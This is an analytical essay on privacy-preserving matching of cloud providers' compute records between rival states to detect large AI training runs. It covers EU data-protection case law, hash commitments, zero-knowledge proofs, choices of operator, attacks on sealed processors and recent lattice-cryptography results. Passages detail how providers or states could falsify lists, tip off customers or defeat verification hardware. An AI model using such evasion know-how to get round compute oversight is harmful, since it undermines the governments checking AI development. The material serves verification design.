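In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice clarified in EDPS v SRB when pseudonymized data are personal data for their recipient. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, an EU agency collected comments from its shareholders and creditors. The agency replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, but kept the list that linked codes to names. The Court held that such data may not be personal for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying the people. The data remain personal for the body that can identify those people, and it must tell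 them who will receive their data even if the recipient could not identify anyone. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025) sees a functional definition of personal data emerging in EU law.

For a cloud match, the French provider would have to treat owners' details as personal data and tell the owners about the matching operator. Whether the codes are also personal data for the operator depends on whether it can link them to owners. If it could test guesses against the codes, it could probably identify some owners. Even if it couldn't, it might have the legal power to make the French provider name a flagged customer. In Breyer, a 2016 case about website visitors' internet addresses, the Court held that they are personal data for a website operator that has legal means of getting the visitor's identity from the internet provider. The operator would therefore do better to assume that privacy law applies, at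 least to customers it may later investigate.

Descriptions of ma3tch also reflect this uncertainty. *Ma3tch*, the conference paper that introduced the method, expands its name as "autonomous anonymous analysis", and *Privacy by design and anonymisation techniques in action* (Balboni and Macenaite, 2013) uses it as a case study of anonymization. FCInet now calls its filters pseudonymized, which looks like the safer term because a recipient that gets a hit can identify the person from its own records.

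*FATF Publication on Public-Private Partnerships and Data Protection Arrangements*, a notice from Malta's financial intelligence unit (FIAU), stresses the importance of starting work on data protection guidance for new partnerships under EU anti-money-laundering law. FATF also wants financial and privacy authorities to issue joint guidance. Cloud providers would need guidance too, from regulators in every participating country, because a court judgment does not tell companies exactly what they may build.

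### After a hit

A match between two lists proves little until somebody examines the records behind it. FIUs have a legal procedure for doing so. EU law requires them to share information on request and on their own initiative, and specifies the minimum that a request must contain. AMLA (2026) found that practice varies widely, even though all the units have FIU.net. It has therefore drawn up common formats for cooperation and simplified the rules on consent, so that information can move faster between units. It has also drafted criteria for deciding when a report concerns another country, which AMLA says FIU.net could apply automatically. Depending on the case, the other country would receive the full report or only its key data.

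Suppose a match finds that the company in the example bought 1.2 × 10^26 operations from its American, French and Singaporean providers. There is no international network of agencies to receive this result. If the company is developing a general-purpose model for the EU market, the Commission could check whether it filed the notice the AI Act requires. If it has a Chinese parent, American officials could ask whether the data centers have the export licenses they need. If neither applies, the governments would know the company's name and how much computing it bought, but they would have no obvious legal basis for demanding the rest of the records and no agreed rules on what they may tell one another.

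Providers could also spoil an investigation. Li and colleagues warn that a bank which learns of an FIU's suspicion may accidentally alert the customer, or close the account before investigators have enough evidence. The customer then moves to another part of the financial system, and the FIU can no longer track them. A developer could likewise move, with its partly trained model, to a provider outside the match.

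Australian law makes it an offense in most circumstances for a bank to reveal that it has reported a customer. Cloud providers generally have no such duty to keep quiet about training runs, and many promise to pass on government requests for data to their business customers unless the law forbids it. Before the first match, governments would have to create an exception to these promises and decide how long it lasts and how a wrongly suspected company can challenge the result.

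Financial intelligence units had a channel for exchanging information before they had ma3tch to match records, and cloud governance would probably have to develop in the same order. FIU.net is more than two decades old, and Balboni and Macenaite describe ma3tch as an addition to the information exchange that already ran through it. The units could act on a hit because they already had a way to ask each other for the file.

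## Why would rival states trust the inputs, the operator and the cryptography?

The United States and China have no arrangement for cloud records like the one between European financial intelligence units, and each would suspect the other of using a match to spy or to hide something. Suppose the company in the example rents its third cluster from a Chinese provider instead of the Singaporean one. It again buys 40 units of 10^24 operations from each provider, and the threshold is 100 units. Before relying on the match, the American government would want to know that the Chinese provider enters its real list, that whoever runs the computation can't cheat, and that nobody can decrypt the messages years later.

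### Three ways to falsify a list

No matching protocol makes a party enter its true list. A provider, perhaps on its government's orders, can lie in three ways:

- It can omit a customer. If the Chinese provider leaves the company out, the other two figures add up to only 80.
- It can alter an entry. If it enters 15 units instead of 40, the total is 95. If it changes one letter of the company's name, exact PSI finds no match.
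- It can invent a customer. Besides revealing whom a competitor serves, this can cause trouble for that customer. If an American developer has bought 60 units at home, the Chinese provider can enter another 50 for it and bring in the inspectors.

A registrar, such as a national company register, could digitally sign each company's name and identification code. Anyone can check the signature, but only the registrar can produce it. If the protocol accepts only signed entries, a provider can no longer make up a company or misspell a name, though it can still copy the signed entry of a real company it has never served.

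To prevent that, the customer has to sign as well. When it opens an account, it would sign a statement that names the provider, and every month it would sign the number of operations on its bill. The provider then needs the customer's help to add an entry or change a figure. But a company that is hiding a training run will agree to sign a bill for 15 units. A state that controls its own company register could also certify as many shell companies as it likes, and a provider could still leave a customer out entirely.

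### Commitments that an auditor can open

A provider can commit to its list before the match and show parts of it to an auditor afterwards. A hash tree lets it open one entry without revealing the others. With four customers, it works like this:

1. The provider combines each entry with a separate random number and hashes the result, which gives four codes.
2. It hashes the first code together with the second, and the third with the fourth.
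3. It hashes the two new codes into a single one and publishes that.
4. If the auditor asks for the third customer, the provider shows the entry, its random number, the fourth code and the joint code of the first two. The auditor repeats the hashing and should arrive at the published code.

For a list of 5,000 customers, the provider has to show only 13 codes along with the entry.

The random numbers are essential because without them, someone could recover a company name from its hash by guessing. This has happened with a paper's title, which is much harder to guess than a company name. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson tweeted the hash of an unreleased paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. In November 2026, Michael DeBono recovered the title with two AI models, essentially by having them guess every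 plausible one.

Audits catch large-scale invention. If 500 of the 5,000 entries are false and the auditor asks for the contracts behind 50 random entries, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 0.995

A single false entry would escape 99 percent of the time.

Omission is harder to catch because the auditor cannot pick a customer who is not on the list. The audit has to start from something else, such as payments or the chips themselves. Suppose the Chinese provider has 100,000 H100 chips and the company is using 13,000 of them. If an inspector picks 30 chips at random, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one is in use by the company. For each chip, the provider must name a customer whose entry it can open. Very large jobs are therefore difficult to hide from random inspections, but the inspector needs access to the data center and some way of checking the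 provider's answers.

### Proving a step without showing the list

A rival state may refuse to show an auditor any real records. Providers could instead use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In every run, they could prove that their entries come from the list they committed to and have valid signatures.

In the Diffie–Hellman example, the American provider, A, raised the French provider B's numbers, 13 and 4, to its secret exponent, 3, and returned the remainders after division by 23, which are 12 and 18. B can use these to find the shared customer only if A used the same exponent as before. A dishonest A could hide the match by using a different one. To rule this out, A publishes 16, the remainder when 9³ is divided by 23, at the start. It can then prove that the exponent that turns 9 into 16 also turns 13 into 12.

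1. A draws a random exponent, 5, and sends B the numbers 9⁵ = 8 and 13⁵ = 4, again keeping only remainders.
2. B replies with a random challenge, say 4.
3. A multiplies the challenge by its secret exponent and adds the random one, which gives 4 × 3 + 5 = 17. Powers repeat after 11 steps in this small group, so A sends 17 − 11 = 6.
4. B checks that 9⁶ equals 8 × 16⁴, since both leave 3, and that 13⁶ equals 4 × 12⁴, since both leave 6.

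If A had used two different exponents, it could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance. The chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 11 here and about 1 in 2^256 in a real system. B does not learn the secret exponent because the random exponent masks it.

These proofs detect whether a provider changed its list or its key after the commitment, but not whether the list it committed to was false.

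| Remedy | Omitted customer | Altered entry | Invented customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar's signature | Missed | Catches misspelled names | Catches companies that do not exist |
| Customer's signature as well | Missed | Caught, unless the customer helps | Caught, unless the customer helps |
| Audit of a committed list | Caught only with outside evidence, such as chip inspections | Caught if the auditor can check the bills | Caught if many entries are false |
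| Zero-knowledge proof | Caught only if the customer was on the committed list | Catches later changes | Catches later additions |

### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that a country's declared computing complies with the rules and checking that there is no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centers.

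Matching helps with the first task because it can show that three declarations that look harmless separately exceed the threshold together. It does little for the second, because if the Chinese provider never declares its job, there is nothing to match. At best, another provider's logs might show heavy traffic to a site that has declared no job.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a more direct check called compute accounting. A data center keeps a register of what its chips have done, lets others verify it, and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. The Chinese provider's 100,000 chips could perform about 310 units of computing in three months. If its verified jobs come to 280 units, the remaining 30 are too few to hide the company's 40-unit job. If they come to 250, the job could fit in the remaining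 60. The provider may reply that the chips were idle, which is often true.

Even the smaller gap is a concern if a customer splits work among providers, because 30 undeclared units at each of four providers add up to 120. Secure computation could total the gaps without revealing any provider's jobs, but somebody would still have to verify the registers. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning parts of declared jobs in a data center that all sides trust, which they call "a tall order".

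Matching and accounting both miss a data center that nobody has declared. Scher and Thiergart expected such sites to be hard to find, especially since distributed training lets many small sites work as one. They thought groups of as few as 5,000 chips might need monitoring. They therefore preferred to track the chips, which come from a narrow supply chain, and to have inspectors count them and install cameras. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists an international chip registry among its policy options. With such a registry, the accountants would know how many chips each country should have.

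Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. They expect that states could get around the three technical layers until research progresses substantially. The layers that rely on people need less preparation, but their value depends on how many accomplices a cheating state needs and how loyal those accomplices are. To leave out a customer with 13,000 chips, a provider would probably need help from staff in sales, billing and operations, any of whom could report the omission. Whistleblowers may well protect against omission better than anything in the matching protocol.

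### Who should run the match?

A single operator is simplest, but designs such as LetheLink fail if the operator colludes with a provider. A state that hosts the operator can pressure both the operator and the provider, so the United States and China would have to find a host that neither could influence.

They could instead use the two-operator design for secret shares, with one American operator and one Chinese. This is safe only if the two do not collude, which is often hard to justify assuming of companies that do business together but quite plausible for rival governments. Verslype and colleagues ruled out spreading records over several servers because their partner institution did not want unmatched records to leave the providers, even as shares. Rival states might have the same objection, and either could stop the match by switching off its server.

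More operators make it harder to block the result. With Shamir's secret sharing, any t of n operators can finish the calculation, or read the figures if they collude, while it takes

n − t + 1

of them to stop the run. With five operators and t = 3, the match survives if two leave, but a government that controls two close allies can read everything. Raising t to 4 protects the figures better and lets any two operators block the result. The choice of t is partly a decision about alliances.

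The two states could also do without an operator. Each would collect its own providers' lists and run the protocol directly with the other. They would not need to find a trusted host, but both would see the result, so either could submit a list chosen to expose the other's records. The state that gets the result first could also quit before the other receives it. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s that no general protocol can prevent this when half of the parties may cheat. The states can limit the damage by matching 5,000 customers in 50 batches of 100, so that a state that quits gains at most one batch over the other.

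Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action that a verification system can trigger. The same rule would suit releasing a customer's name. If the participating governments split the decryption key between them, none can turn a code into a name alone.

### A sealed processor in somebody's country

A trusted execution environment promises to replace the operator with a machine. The participants would use it as follows:

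1. They inspect the matching program and compute its hash.
2. The processor loads the program into its sealed area, hashes it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The participants check the signature and compare the two hashes. If they agree, each participant encrypts its records so that only the sealed area can read them, and sends them.
4. The program matches the records and releases only the agreed result.

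The processor keeps most of its data in separate memory chips, so it encrypts whatever it stores there. In the autumn of 2025, several academic teams showed that people with physical access to an Intel or AMD server can defeat this protection by putting a small circuit board between the processor and the memory. The cheapest board cost about $50 and the others less than $1,000.

Some of the attacks worked because the same value in the same place always produces the same encrypted text. An attacker who records the traffic can recognize repeated values, much as a provider can recognize equal names by their equal hashes. Some teams recovered the key that signs the hash in step 2. With that key, an attacker can make an ordinary computer pass for a sealed one and read everything the participants send. The manufacturers responded that they do not design these products to withstand physical attacks.

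A state that hosts the machine has unlimited physical access to it and far more money than a university laboratory. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Baker and colleagues add that a state may not trust the supplier. China, for instance, might suspect that an American company had built a back door into its processor.

These problems are easier to manage when matching records than when monitoring AI in general, because a match needs one ordinary server instead of thousands of chips. Rival states could keep the server in a room that they both guard, as Baker and colleagues propose for small trusted clusters. They could also buy several identical servers, use one chosen at random and take the others apart to look for modifications.

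| Arrangement | What one cheating state can gain | Who can stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| One operator | All the results if it controls the operator, and other providers' customers if it also controls a provider | The operator |
| Two operators, both needed | Nothing beyond the result | Either operator |
| Five operators, any three enough | Nothing alone, but all the figures if it controls three | Any three operators |
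| Direct match between two states | The answer, while the other state gets none | Either state |
| Sealed processor | Possibly all the records, if it hosts the machine | The host |

The table assumes protection against malicious parties. In every arrangement, a provider can also refuse to enter its list.

### Inspecting the code and paying for protection

Each participant should be able to read the program's source code, compile it and get exactly the same file that the others are running. Even if the files match, the design they implement may be flawed. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents look for flaws in published cryptographic designs and broke eight, at settings or on claims that the designers had stated.

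One flawed design was a lattice-based commitment that could be opened to any message, so a provider that had used it could show an auditor any list it liked. Another design hashed two different messages of equal length to the same code. In every case the underlying mathematical problem remained hard, and the flaw was in what the designers had built on top of it. Before a match, each state would therefore be wise to have its own cryptographers and AI systems attack the complete protocol, and perhaps to write its own version of the software.

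Security against malicious parties also requires more computing, for example to add secret checksums to shared figures. The participants jointly hold a multiplier that none of them knows, say 7, and attach to each figure a second set of shares for 7 times that figure. Calculating modulo 1,009, a total of 105 has the checksum 735. If a participant changes the total to 155, the correct checksum becomes 155 × 7 = 1,085, which is 76 modulo 1,009. Without knowing the multiplier, the cheater has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the correct checksum. Real systems use much larger numbers. The checksums double the amount of data in additions and add rather more overhead to multiplications.

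The measured overhead of protection ranges from under 3 percent for Ling and colleagues' fastest protocol to a nearly 20-fold slowdown for secure counts and sums. In the Diffie–Hellman protocol, the proof of equal exponents takes about six extra exponentiations per name, which adds three seconds for 5,000 names if each exponentiation takes a tenth of a millisecond. Even if protection made a ten-second match 100 times slower, the match would take 17 minutes. That hardly matters for a match run once a month, so rival states have no good reason to skip the protection to save time.

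### Messages that a rival can keep

Encryption that is secure today may not be secure in 2040, so someone could record an encrypted message now and decrypt it then. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) advises ordinary internet users to watch for this risk and notes that current browsers and the Signal app mostly protect against it. They encrypt the connection with post-quantum methods, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

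A more secure connection keeps out eavesdroppers, but the rival in a match receives the messages anyway, so only the matching protocol can protect the lists from it. In the small Diffie–Hellman example, the American provider sent 8 and the French provider returned 16. Anyone who can solve 8ˣ = 16 modulo 23 finds the French exponent, 5. They can then hash every plausible company name, raise the hashes to the fifth power and compare the results with the French list. Finding such an exponent, known as the discrete logarithm problem, is infeasible for ordinary computers with the much larger numbers used in practice, but a large quantum computer could do it.

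Many cloud records will be stale by the time such a machine exists. A competitor gains little from knowing who rented chips ten years ago. But owners' birth dates and ID numbers stay sensitive for life, and a government that rents computing power through front companies may want to hide its link to those companies for decades.

The methods differ in how well they would hold up.

| Method | What protects the inputs | What a participant with a large quantum computer could learn from old messages |
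|---|---|---|
| Diffie–Hellman matching, including versions that split the key among governments | Discrete logarithms | Which guessed names were on the lists |
| Fast PSI based on oblivious transfer | Usually discrete logarithms during setup, then hashing and similar operations | The same, unless the setup was post-quantum |
| LetheLink | Ordinary encryption with secret keys | Very little, as far as anyone knows |
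| Adding up secret shares | The missing shares | Nothing |
| Homomorphic encryption | Usually structured lattices | Uncertain since November 2026 |

Secret sharing is the only method in the table whose protection needs no unproven assumption. A single share, such as the 731 in the earlier example, fits every possible figure equally well, so no computer can ever work out the figure from one share. Three operators can even multiply and compare figures with the same protection, provided no two of them collude. But the shares have to travel between countries, and an eavesdropper who recorded and decrypted every connection would have all of them. The operators would therefore need to protect the connections with post-quantum encryption or with keys delivered by courier.

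LetheLink depends on symmetric encryption, in which both sides use the same key. Known quantum attacks weaken it much less than they weaken cryptography based on discrete logarithms, but unexpected attacks are still possible. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that an AI model had improved attacks on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, and had significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. Neither result affected systems in use.

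### What the lattice results changed

Most lattice encryption relies on a problem called learning with errors. Suppose the secret is 5 and the calculations are again modulo 23. The public information is that 3 times the secret is about 16 and 7 times it is about 11. The exact answers are 15 and 12, so each published value is off by 1. Anyone can try all 23 possibilities for a single unknown, but with hundreds of unknowns, the errors make the equations extremely hard to solve.

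Storing 256 equations in 256 unknowns takes 65,536 coefficients. Structured lattices need only 256, because each later equation reuses the first one's coefficients in a shifted order, with some signs changed. Cryptographers have long worried that attackers could exploit this pattern. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued in June that one family of structured lattices, ideal lattices, had already been weakened so much that no expert would recommend building on them.

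On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results by an internal Claude model. They run to 541 pages, and Anthropic also had the proofs checked by computer, according to HiSolutions' *Claudes Angriff auf die Kryptografie bleibt Theorie* (2026). The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured problems much faster than anyone had thought possible for very large sizes. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, or CIRG, is an independent panel of 21 cryptographers, several of whom had seen the results two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out smaller factors, as

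n^(poly(k) × log n)

Here n, the degree, is the length of the repeating row. The rank, k, is the number of such blocks the scheme combines, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k.

For a fixed rank, this grows far more slowly than an exponential. For example, when n doubles from 256 to 512, n^(log₂ n) rises from 2^64 to 2^81, while 2^n rises from 2^256 to 2^512. The attack would actually need far more operations than this example suggests. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards from NIST. Older attacks on these standards need fewer operations but are still far out of reach. The standards reach their higher security levels by increasing k while keeping n at 256, and the new attack gains its advantage only as n grows.

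Experts disagreed somewhat about the implications. Before the papers were out, Aaronson concluded that these structured problems could no longer be assumed to be hard for quantum computers, and he argued for unstructured lattices despite their larger keys. In a later update, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), he added that the computation required also grows exponentially with the rank, so the practical effect might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce that growth. CIRG expects improvements soon but recommends that organizations continue to adopt the post-quantum standards, because much smaller quantum computers could break the older systems. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers and none on unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthen the theoretical basis for unstructured lattices.

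CIRG mentions separate attacks that run on ordinary computers and target structured lattices. These attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, and they take only slightly less than exponential time.

### Does the attack reach homomorphic encryption?

The schemes that governments might use to add up encrypted figures mostly rely on Ring-LWE, the rank-one structured version of learning with errors. CIRG lists some versions of Ring-LWE among the affected problems but does not mention homomorphic encryption. No published analysis appears to settle whether the schemes in use rely on those versions.

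There are reasons to worry more about homomorphic encryption than about the NIST standards. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) reassured users that standardized schemes have degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024, much smaller than the attack requires. Homomorphic encryption needs larger degrees. The typical settings behind the estimate for Project Aurora had polynomials with 16,384 coefficients, 64 times the degree of ML-KEM. These schemes also have a rank of one, so they get the least protection from the attack's dependence on rank.

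However, Ryan also stressed that the modulus and the size of the errors strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. ML-KEM calculates with numbers of about 12 bits, while the homomorphic example used about 400, so estimates for one do not directly apply to the other. Until cryptographers have done the calculation, states should probably not send a rival homomorphically encrypted records that must stay secret for decades. For totals that lose their value within a few years, the risk looks small, since the attack needs a large quantum computer and would be impractical for now even with one.

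Other post-quantum methods may not be safer just because they avoid lattices. Ivezic (October 2026) reported in *Classic McEliece* that researchers now estimate that breaking the scheme of that name, which is based on error-correcting codes, would take less computation than its designers claimed. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, advised against using it in new systems, although nobody has a practical attack.

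Cryptographers trust a problem mainly because many people have tried and failed to solve it. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring Human Cryptanalysis Effort*, describes a project by Matthew Green that used AI models to estimate how much work people have put into such attempts, based on about 16,000 candidate papers. By this estimate, lattices overtook elliptic curves in the amount of effort only recently. Because the estimate covers human work, it may become a poor guide to how far a problem can be trusted now that AI models can also search for attacks.

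### Weaknesses that nobody has named

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods, but they have moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

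US agencies had warned of these discoveries three days earlier in two notices. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA) alone called them "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but in the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies reported no immediate and widespread threat.

A match between providers could be at risk if the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, which most Diffie–Hellman protocols now use. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out, in discussing Bitcoin, that the companies' statement leaves open whether elliptic curves are affected. The possibility is hard to dismiss because the companies recommend replacing today's public-key methods, which include elliptic curves. States that plan a match in 2027 would do better to wait for more details or to choose a protocol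 without elliptic curves.

This uncertainty also creates a political problem, because two American companies and the US government know which algorithms are weak, but the Chinese and French governments may not. If the United States proposed a matching protocol based on elliptic curves, China could reasonably ask whether American agencies knew how to read China's list.

CIRG advises organizations to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations and to build systems that let them replace any scheme quickly. Ordinary encryption schemes are easy to combine, because a sender can encrypt a message twice and an attacker has to break both layers. Running two matching protocols side by side would weaken security, because breaking either one would reveal the list. Providers would instead have to nest them, passing each name through one scrambling function and the result through another, so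 that testing a guessed name would require both keys. Post-quantum functions of this kind exist but are much slower, which is tolerable for lists of a few thousand names.

Replacing a broken scheme protects only future matches, because a rival keeps the messages from past ones. Providers that expect to match with rivals should therefore enter as little as possible from the start: a company code and a rounded number of operations, but no birth dates, home addresses or ID numbers.
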